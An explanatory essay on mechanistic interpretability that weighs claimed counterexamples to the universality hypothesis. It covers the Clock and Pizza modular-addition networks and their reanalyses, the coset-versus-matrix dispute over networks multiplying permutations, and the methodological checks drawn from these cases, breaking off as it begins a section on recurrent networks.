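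The two scores differ only in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, w is 30 degrees. The numbers 8 and 6 are two hours apart, so the factor is cos 30° = 0.87. The table compares the scores each method gives the correct answer.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 2 | On the rim, at 7 | 1 | 1 |
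| 8 and 6 | 2 | Towards 7, near the rim | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 2 | Halfway from the centre to 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | The centre | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | The centre | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 sum to 8, while 10 and 4 sum to 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so every candidate answer scores zero for both. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the factor is still only about 0.03. Networks compensate by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

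### How the two networks seemed to differ

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both answered every question correctly. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the model could only add the embeddings together before its ReLU layer. Model B had ordinary attention.

They first checked which formula described Model A's scores. For each of its three main circles, they removed everything else from the embeddings and recorded the scores for all combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

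Next they measured gradient symmetricity, which compares how a score responds to a small change in the embedding of a with how it responds to the same change in the embedding of b. A Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 100%. In a Clock, the response to a change in one input depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

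Their third measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the correct answer's score. It is the average spread of that score among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the score, as in a Pizza. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

Restricting each network to one circle showed the same contrast. Model A's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b.

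Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. They mixed the ordinary attention weights with constant ones in proportions α and 1 − α, drawing α at random between 0 and 1. Among networks of the same width, those with low α measured like Pizzas and those with high α like Clocks, with a clear transition between them. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks. After several tries, they found a very wide network with full attention that counted as a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. They suggested that some networks near the transition were hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

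Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks reliably rediscover familiar algorithms, and concluded that they don't. Later researchers read the result as a counterexample to universality. It looked like a good one because the networks differed greatly even though they shared their data and almost all of their design.

However, Model B's gradient symmetricity was 33%, a hint that it was not a pure Clock. If a network follows the Clock formula exactly, its gradient symmetricity for a pair of inputs on one circle is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

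### One template for both networks

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two forms of one algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone.

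At first they expected networks to use the theorem exactly when p has suitable factors, which a prime such as 59 does not. With p = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds only to a number's remainder on division by 6, and their networks did tend to learn frequencies that divide 66. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike.

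McCracken and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for its frequency, which they call an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood. Another frequency orders the numbers differently, so its neighbourhoods contain different numbers, and after a few frequencies only the correct answer has strong support from all of them. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. When they varied p, the number of frequencies that networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve in Clock, Pizza and simpler designs.

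They also tested individual neurons. They call a neuron simple if its input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. They replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves of this kind in networks of many sizes and training settings, and in most cases the network still answered every question correctly. Neurons in the later layers of deeper transformers needed extra terms that depend on a + b, as in a Clock.

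This reply leaves most of the original finding intact. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. They use "algorithm" to mean the whole network's strategy, whereas Zhong and colleagues used it to mean the computation on one circle, so both groups can be right. But Olah and colleagues stated universality as a claim about features and circuits. If the circuits differ and the networks share only an overall strategy, that claim has failed for this pair of networks and a more abstract one has replaced it.

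The more abstract claim is also easy to satisfy. Their central theorem is that simple neurons respond to approximate cosets, but they concede in an appendix that "all sinusoidal functions" satisfy it. A sinusoidal neuron's activation is high near its peak, so the numbers it responds to must be neighbours on its circle. The theorem therefore adds little to the observation that the neurons are sinusoidal.

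The template still has content, because some networks don't fit it. A network with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings learns all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies, so the number of frequencies grows in proportion to p rather than to its logarithm. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and ask whether such networks learn "something significantly different". Some evidence suggests that the template also applies beyond toy models. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes groups of neurons in the language model Llama that handle addition on separate circles, some for remainders after division by 2 and others for remainders after division by 5.

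### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, largely the same team made a more specific argument. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the shapes that the two networks' activations form. They began with a simple neuron of frequency f, whose value before the ReLU is

N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), with θ_a = 2πfa/p and θ_b = 2πfb/p

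The phases φ and ψ set which values of a and b excite the neuron most. Suppose that the two phases are equal in every neuron. The formula can then be rearranged as

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

No matter how many neurons share the frequency, their values depend on a and b only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, which is twice the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm. If we plot them for every pair of inputs, the points fill a disc.

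If φ and ψ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the group of neurons carries four numbers instead of two: cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which one angle gives a and the other gives b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on how the phases are distributed, simple neurons always produce one of these two shapes.

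The Clock cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a simple neuron, because the Clock needs products such as cos θ_a · cos θ_b, and no sum of a function of a and a function of b equals such a product. So only measurements of real neurons, not the theorem, can show that trained networks avoid the Clock.

The most direct measurement used the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. From each network, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took all the first-layer neurons that shared one frequency and looked for the directions in which their values varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The shape matters more than the number of directions, because a Clock would also need only two, but its points would all lie on the rim. Neurons in both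 networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which inputs excited each neuron most. They compared the distributions of these inputs using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention was about 0.03. Networks of a third design, which receive the two embeddings side by side, were at least 0.17 from both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used different training settings from Zhong and colleagues, including a much weaker penalty on large weights, so their results show that the similarity is common but not that every network from 2023 had it.

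This is good evidence that the first layer of the supposed Clock network is mainly a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues have not retracted their result, but the two networks are no longer convincing as opposites. In the full paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that their results restore "the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true". In a shorter summary, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they drop the word "possibility" and say that the finding restores the hypothesis "in this setting". The first wording is better, because removing a counterexample does not confirm a strict claim.

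### What the earlier measurements still show

A reanalysis should also explain why the original measurements came out as they did. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that both of the 2023 measures track how far the two phases in each neuron differ. Networks that add the embeddings have equal phases, and they score high on gradient symmetricity and low on distance irrelevance. Networks that receive the embeddings side by side are at the other extreme. Ordinary attention lets a network move its phases apart to some extent, so networks that use it are spread between these extremes. On this account, the transition that Zhong and colleagues found is a gradual change within one kind of solution, which would also explain the apparent hybrids.

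The explanation is plausible, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues overstate how well the measures agree with it. They recalculated both measures over every combination of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 combinations for gradient symmetricity. They describe the distance between ordinary and constant attention as small, but in their table they report a distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a "very strong difference", and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which they label moderate.

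They also stress that neither measure always tells the two designs apart. This is true of individual networks, but two groups can overlap and still differ on average, as the body weights of two dog breeds can.

The one-circle test is harder to reconcile with the new account. With only one circle, Model A failed on nearly opposite inputs and Model B did not. If Model B's first layer received only the midpoint, it should have done poorly on those inputs too, so its attention must be supplying something more than the midpoint.

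Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a possible difference between the two designs. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons combine the simple wave with a second, Clock-like term that depends on a + b. They say attention provides the multiplication that a Clock needs, but too weakly for all the neurons to use it. In their shorter summary, they likewise write that both designs contain both "motifs", with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the scores. The evidence therefore better supports the view that the designs are mostly the same, with a measurable difference, than the full paper's claim that both "implement the same algorithm".

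### How much must two solutions share?

The networks that receive the embeddings side by side are evidence against calling all these solutions the same, because their first layers form a torus instead of a disc. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this design gave "radically different" results from one that adds the embeddings. These networks could have served as the counterexample to universality instead of the Clock.

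Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues answer that the disc is a flattened torus. The torus has four coordinates, and adding the first to the third and the second to the fourth gives the disc. They suggest that all their networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. They also suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it.

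This claim would hold even if the Clock and the Pizza differed, so it can't show that they are the same. The torus is the two input embeddings side by side, and the circle is the correct answer. Any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly computes a map from that torus to that circle. Even a pure Clock would qualify, since the proposed map is the pair of trigonometric identities that defines the Clock.

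Whether two networks count as different depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Any two that always answer correctly are the same if we describe only their inputs and outputs, but almost any two differ if we describe their exact weights. A defender of universality can therefore dismiss a counterexample by using less detail, and a critic can produce one by using more.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found the same difficulty when they tried to define when two networks share an algorithm. A definition that fixes no level of abstraction leads to what they call "pathological" results, so they tie each interpretation to a chosen level. To compare networks without knowing their algorithms, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. They then test whether a network's activations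 resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks cannot be distinguished this way, and a score near 0 means they nearly always can.

To calibrate the test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count duplicates. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers made from the same program scored high, pairs made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs that mixed sorting with counting averaged 0.01. The 0.43 average shows that two solutions can share a general approach but differ in detail, and that a test can measure this partial similarity instead of giving only a yes or no.

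Their similarity measure is how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, and vice versa. By that measure, two discs would match, but a disc and a torus should not. A linear map can flatten a torus into a disc, but it can't turn the disc back into a torus, because a and b can't be recovered separately from their sum.

For modular addition, the verdict on each pair of designs depends on the level as follows.

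| What has to match | Ordinary and constant attention | Adding and side-by-side embeddings | What would count as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall strategy (McCracken and colleagues) | Same | Same | Neurons that are not waves, or a number of frequencies that grows in proportion to p |
| The shape of the first layer's activations | Same, apart from some Clock-like terms | Different | A torus in one network and a disc in the other |
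| How the scores respond to each input (Zhong and colleagues) | Different on average, with overlap | Different | A clear gap in gradient symmetricity |

The right level depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to reuse an explanation of one network on another may need only the overall strategy. Someone who wants to predict which inputs will fail when part of the network is damaged needs to know how it treats opposite pairs, and for that purpose Model A and Model B are different. But a defender can't choose the level after seeing the networks. They have to fill in the right-hand column first, with something a trained network could plausibly do.

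*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) follows this pattern in a related problem. It compares the features that sparse autoencoders find in networks trained from different random starts, and tests the hypothesis that the networks differ only by a rotation of activation space. In a toy model, the correlations between matching features ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 before any adjustment and from 0.27 to 0.74 after allowing for the rotation. Comparing a network with itself gave 0.96 or more. Because the adjustment allowed only a rotation, the comparison could show that rotation accounts for much of the difference but not all of it.

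### Networks without circles

Later papers mostly describe modular addition in terms that fit both the Clock and the Pizza. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) cites both Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. for the finding that networks place their inputs on a circle and turn addition into rotation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites the same two studies among others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes the learned algorithm as "trigonometric identities implementing modular addition". Readers who see only these summaries will not learn that anyone disputed how the network uses the circle.

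The evidence that networks represent numbers on a circle is weaker than these descriptions suggest. Zhong and colleagues set aside every network whose embeddings failed a test for circularity. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The cut-off was strict, at 99.5% of a perfect score, so some of the rejected networks may have had slightly imperfect circles. Others clearly had something else, such as embeddings arranged along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

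The 2025 replies do not settle what these networks do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state their result only "under certain conditions on the structure of learned embeddings", and their analysis starts from points on a circle. McCracken and colleagues found waves in networks with a wide range of training settings, which is some reason to expect waves in these networks too. But a network that adds correctly from embeddings on a line, with neurons that are not waves, would differ from the others even in its overall strategy. Zhong and colleagues may already have trained such a network, and it would be a stronger counterexample to universality than the Clock and the Pizza were.

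## Check competing readings of a network that multiplies permutations

Reporting a counterexample inside a network requires interpreting the network, and the interpretation can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues offered the Clock and the Pizza as descriptions of two different networks. In the dispute over permutations, however, two groups trained networks of the same design on the same task and drew incompatible conclusions about how they work. The first group had already used its conclusion to judge universality. A third group later argued that both had described the individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons combine.

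### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of items. Multiplying two permutations means applying the right-hand one and then the left-hand one, which gives another permutation. The order usually matters. The 120 permutations of five items form a group, which means that multiplication is associative, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers in modular addition also form a group, with addition in place of multiplication.

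A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations leave item 5 in its place. Multiplying all 24 on the left by one permutation gives a coset, a block of the same size. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where item 5 can end up. Another subgroup contains the 60 even permutations, those produced by an even number of swaps. Its only other coset contains the 60 odd ones. A product is even if both permutations are even or both are odd, just as with sums of whole numbers.

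A matrix representation assigns each element a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. Here are the matrices for two permutations of three items and for their product:

| Permutation | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap items 1 and 2 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Swap items 1 and 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| The first times the second | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

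The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, from top left to bottom right. For these matrices, the trace is the number of items that stay in place: one for each swap and zero for the product. Mathematicians call the trace of an element's matrix the character of that element. No element has a larger character than the identity.

An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. The 5-by-5 matrices for five items split into a part that is always 1 and a 4-by-4 "standard" representation. The standard character is the number of items that stay in place, minus one. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Permutations of five items have seven irreducible representations.

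### A network that multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to multiply group elements by multiplying their matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

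Since c⁻¹ undoes c, the element abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c is the right answer, so no other candidate can score higher. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). This is twice the Clock score, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

Their main evidence came from one network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on permutations of five items. The network's scores correlated at 0.77 with the standard character and 0.51 with the sign character, and the two characters together explained 85% of the variance. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, as expected if they store the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the one entry of the sign matrix. In the hidden layer, 119 neurons belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign representation, and the other 2 were always off.

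Chughtai and colleagues also removed parts of the hidden activations. When they removed the part corresponding to the standard matrix ρ(ab), the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts corresponding to ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

Chughtai and colleagues then used the algorithm to test universality in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. In the weak form, networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They studied seven groups and two network designs, and concluded that every network used the same algorithm. But the representations varied. Among 50 networks trained on permutations of five items from different random starts, most learned the sign and standard representations, while some learned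 others or more than two. They considered this compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong form.

### A network that sorts permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the set-up and trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. They noticed that the input a neuron received from the left-hand permutation often took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup, and that the input from the right-hand permutation did the same. More than 99% of neurons followed such a pattern to some degree, and most followed it almost exactly.

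The simplest case is a neuron that detects parity. It receives +1 from an even left-hand permutation and −1 from an odd one. The signs are reversed for the right-hand permutation. The neuron adds the two values and applies a ReLU.

| Left | Right | Sum | Output after ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
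| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

(In their text, Stander and colleagues swap the outputs of the last two rows, but their formula and diagram agree with the table.)

The sum is zero exactly when the product is even, but the ReLU also turns −2 into zero. An output of 2 therefore means that the product is odd, while an output of zero can come from either an even or an odd product. A second neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 2 when the first neuron's sum is −2, so the two outputs together determine the parity. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two parity neurons.

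Other neurons test where a single item goes. Suppose the right-hand permutation sends item 5 to place k, and the left-hand one sends whatever is in place j to place 1. The product sends item 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the left-hand permutation as j runs from 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the right-hand one as k does. The two inputs cancel only when j = k, so a nonzero sum rules out every answer that puts item 5 in place 1. Testing all 25 combinations of item and place identifies the product. On this reading, the network narrows down the answer by elimination, much as in the approximate Chinese Remainder account of modular addition, and never multiplies matrices larger than 1 × 1.

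### Why the same evidence fits both readings

A network that only counted shared cosets would also produce scores that follow the characters. Suppose it scores a candidate c by the number of items that c and the true product ab send to the same place. The right answer scores 5, and any other scores at most 3. This count equals the number of items that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is one more than the standard character of abc⁻¹. The scores would therefore correlate perfectly with the standard character, even though the network multiplied no matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a related result for other subgroups that meet certain conditions.

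The evidence from the embeddings is ambiguous for a similar reason. Any function that depends only on which item goes to place 1, and that averages to zero, is a weighted sum of entries of the standard representation's matrices. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average to zero, so a coset neuron of this kind lies entirely within the standard representation.

Chughtai and colleagues also had evidence that looked stronger. They recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations almost exactly, but they first projected the activations onto the space of functions spanned by the matrix entries. Any network whose neurons span that space would give the same result after a suitable change of axes. The recovery shows that the information is present, but not how the network computed it.

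Stander and colleagues also listed findings that they thought only cosets could explain. Neurons that tested for the same coset had similar effects on the network's scores, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons for different but closely related subgroups had an average correlation of almost zero, even though they often shared a representation. This favours cosets as a description of what individual neurons do. But coset neurons could still be parts of a larger computation that is best described with matrices.

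### Interventions and the Duhem–Quine problem

Stander and colleagues therefore tried to "break" the circuit to learn how it works. If neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one input should ruin the network's performance, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because each neuron would then respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. All three predictions held. Stander and colleagues called the improvement from absolute values "very strange" and said that the matrix multiplication reading did not predict it.

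Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using cosets. The table compares the average accuracy of 128 networks of each kind.

| Change to the network | Permutations of five items (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
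|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The directions of the effects all match. Their sizes matter less because Wu and colleagues had trained their networks for less time. Absolute values also reduced the loss in both cases. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. In the networks they studied, the x terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added. Replacing the ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles the activations, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

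This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. No test bears on a claim by itself. A claim H predicts an observation O only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, such as the soundness of a measurement. If O fails to appear, logic shows only that they are not all true:

If (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) then O. Not O. Therefore, not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

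When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers questioned the assumption that they knew of every planet, rather than Newton's theory of gravity, and this led to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers also tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, but they failed because this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

Stander and colleagues' argument against matrix multiplication depended on the auxiliary assumption that only a coset network would improve when given absolute values. The networks that add modulo 53 show that it is false. The intervention worked as reported, but its effect is not evidence for cosets over other algorithms that would produce the same effect.

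Refutation is still possible despite this problem, because researchers can often test an auxiliary assumption separately, as Wu and colleagues did. But they should check the assumptions before treating a failed prediction as a refutation. Likewise, a defender of universality who blames the interpretation of a network should test that interpretation, because otherwise the same excuse could be used against every counterexample.

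### A combined account with a proof

Wu and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations of five items and found that the two readings describe the same neurons. In the standard representation, every permutation's matrix shuffles the same five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The permutation's inverse sends one of these vectors to one of the five positions, and a neuron's left-hand input depends on that position's component along a fixed direction. The input can therefore take only five values and is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of matrix entries from a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a single input to a neuron has both properties if and only if it depends in this way on a vector's component along a fixed direction.

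Neither earlier account had explained how such neurons produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not say which values a neuron must give to each coset, although some choices that cancel correctly would still leave the network inaccurate. Wu and colleagues found that networks use a neuron, or a group of neurons, for every pair of vectors u and v from the set. Together, these neurons give a candidate c the score

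score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU(dᵀ(u − v))

where the sum covers all pairs and d is the fixed direction. For the correct answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the identity, so the product uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v is large only when u and v are the same vector. Those pairs contribute nothing, because u − v is zero. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some vectors onto others, and the minus sign then lowers the score.

The account also explains why networks in the 2023 work learned the standard representation much more often than another 4-by-4 representation. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations of equal size equally often. The smallest suitable set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons.

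To verify the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by more than this limit in the idealised network, the real network must also get it right. A good explanation should make this calculation quicker than trying every input.

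Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because such a program assumes the worst case wherever the account leaves something unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices.

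Wu and colleagues learned more from the failures of their own program. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45% departed from the account, for example because d varied between pairs of vectors. Yet all 100 networks fitted the earlier descriptions of their neurons, both in terms of cosets and in terms of representations. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

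He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, in a form that matches the one Wu and colleagues observed. The proof is for a simplified network that squares each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU, and it does not establish that neurons are constant on cosets. It also covers only networks that train on the whole multiplication table, so it does not address how a network gets unseen products right.

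### Which verdict on universality survives?

Strong universality, the strict claim that the same circuits form every time, fails whether or not networks multiply matrices. Stander et al. rejected the matrix-multiplication reading, but they too found that the mix of subgroups varied between networks. He et al. offer a reason for such variation. In groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the representation that happens to be strongest in a neuron at the start of training comes to dominate that neuron.

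The positive half of the verdict is less secure. Chughtai and colleagues based weak universality on the finding that every network used one algorithm, but that finding depends on their reading of the networks. Wu and colleagues' combined account could replace that algorithm, but it fits only about half of their networks. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still reports, as an empirical finding, that trained networks multiply group elements using irreducible representations. It adds that the choice of representations varies with the random start, which is better supported.

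### Two groups with the same characters

In June 2026, Brook Stefanou posted a test of the two readings on the forum LessWrong, as a first project in interpretability. It compares two groups of 104 elements whose characters match, so any measurement based only on characters gives the same result for both. The groups are the dihedral group, which consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, and the dicyclic group.

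The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of two elements, while the dicyclic group has only one. This difference should matter if networks use cosets. Both groups have 25 irreducible representations made of 2-by-2 matrices. All 25 can be written with real numbers for the dihedral group, but 13 of the dicyclic group's require complex numbers. That difference should matter if networks multiply matrices.

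Stefanou trained small transformers on both groups from 138 random seeds. The networks for both groups generalised on 105 seeds, and Stefanou compared these networks in two ways.

The first comparison used a linear probe to predict the product's coset from a network's activations. The probe was often 100% accurate, but any coset can be read from a large enough collection of representations. Stefanou therefore subtracted the accuracy obtained from only the four or five representations that the network relied on most. On average, no accuracy remained for either group. Stefanou concluded that this "rules out a coset advantage".

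The second comparison measured how much more of the variation in a network's scores the full matrices explain than the characters do. The average gap was 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group, and the dihedral gap was larger on 70 of the 105 seeds. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0019). Stefanou had predicted the opposite, because real matrices contain fewer independent numbers than complex ones, and has no explanation for the result. By the Duhem–Quine argument, either the representation reading or the assumption that fewer numbers mean a smaller gap may be wrong, and Stefanou sensibly leaves the question open.

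Both measures are correlational, so neither can show what a network uses. The coset probe also covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The 52 subgroups generated by reflections are not normal, so the probe left out nearly all of the subgroups that made the dihedral group a good choice. Stander and colleagues found neurons that detect an item's place, and these also use subgroups that are not normal.

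The subtraction could also hide a real coset mechanism. Stander and colleagues' coset neurons each lie within one representation, so under the coset reading, too, nothing should be left over. The null result is therefore compatible with McCracken, Wei and colleagues' finding in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* that coset and approximate coset circuits play a key role in such networks.

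The second measure also shows that a null result can mislead. In an earlier write-up, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, Stefanou had only 27 seeds on which both groups generalised. The averages were 0.074 and 0.055, with p = 0.25, and Stefanou called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". The gap of 0.019 was close to the 0.025 found later, so the sample was probably too small to distinguish it from chance.

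Networks took about 22,000 passes through the training data to generalise on the dihedral group and about 40,000 on the dicyclic group. This was the clearest difference between the groups, and neither reading predicts it. It may depend on the size of the network, since it nearly vanished in a few runs with networks four times as wide.

### Three checks on an interpretation

These disputes suggest three checks to make before using an interpretation as a counterexample:

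1. **Calibrate the measurement on a known answer.** Stefanou first tested the measures on addition modulo 113, where full matrices can explain no more than characters do, and the second measure correctly gave exactly zero. But 113 is prime, so this calibration could not show whether the probe would detect a coset mechanism if there were one. That would require a network known to use cosets, which researchers could build by setting the weights by hand. The addition networks of Wu and colleagues provide the opposite check, a case where a test for cosets should find nothing.

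2. **Use an independent method.** A second method helps only if it does not share the assumptions of the first. More correlations with characters could not have separated the two readings, however many networks anyone trained. Attempting a proof exposed gaps that the earlier measurements had missed.

3. **Find a prediction on which the readings differ.** Both sides should derive their predictions before the experiment. Stefanou suggests removing the information in the representations that cosets can't express, to see whether the network still works. In the networks tested so far, the coset information can fill all 64 dimensions of the activations, which leaves nothing separate to remove, but a wider network would have room. The test should also include subgroups that are not normal. And since the two readings largely agree about individual neurons, the most useful predictions will concern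 how neurons combine, such as how many of them a representation needs.

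## Judge how far a counterexample in a small recurrent network reaches

Even a counterexample that passes the checks on its interpretation comes from one kind of network performing one task. Csordás and colleagues offered such a case against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Read literally, the strong form covers all the features of every neural network, so a network with 48 units can refute it. But most people who cite the LRH want to know about large language models, and the result matters to them only if those models share the conditions that led the small network to store information nonlinearly.

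### The repeat task

Csordás and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep everything they retain in a single list of numbers called the state. Theirs were gated recurrent units (GRUs). Each number h in a GRU's state has a gate z, between 0 and 1, that sets how far a new value u replaces the old one:

updated h = (1 − z)h + zu

A gate near 1 lets the current symbol in, and a gate near 0 shuts it out.

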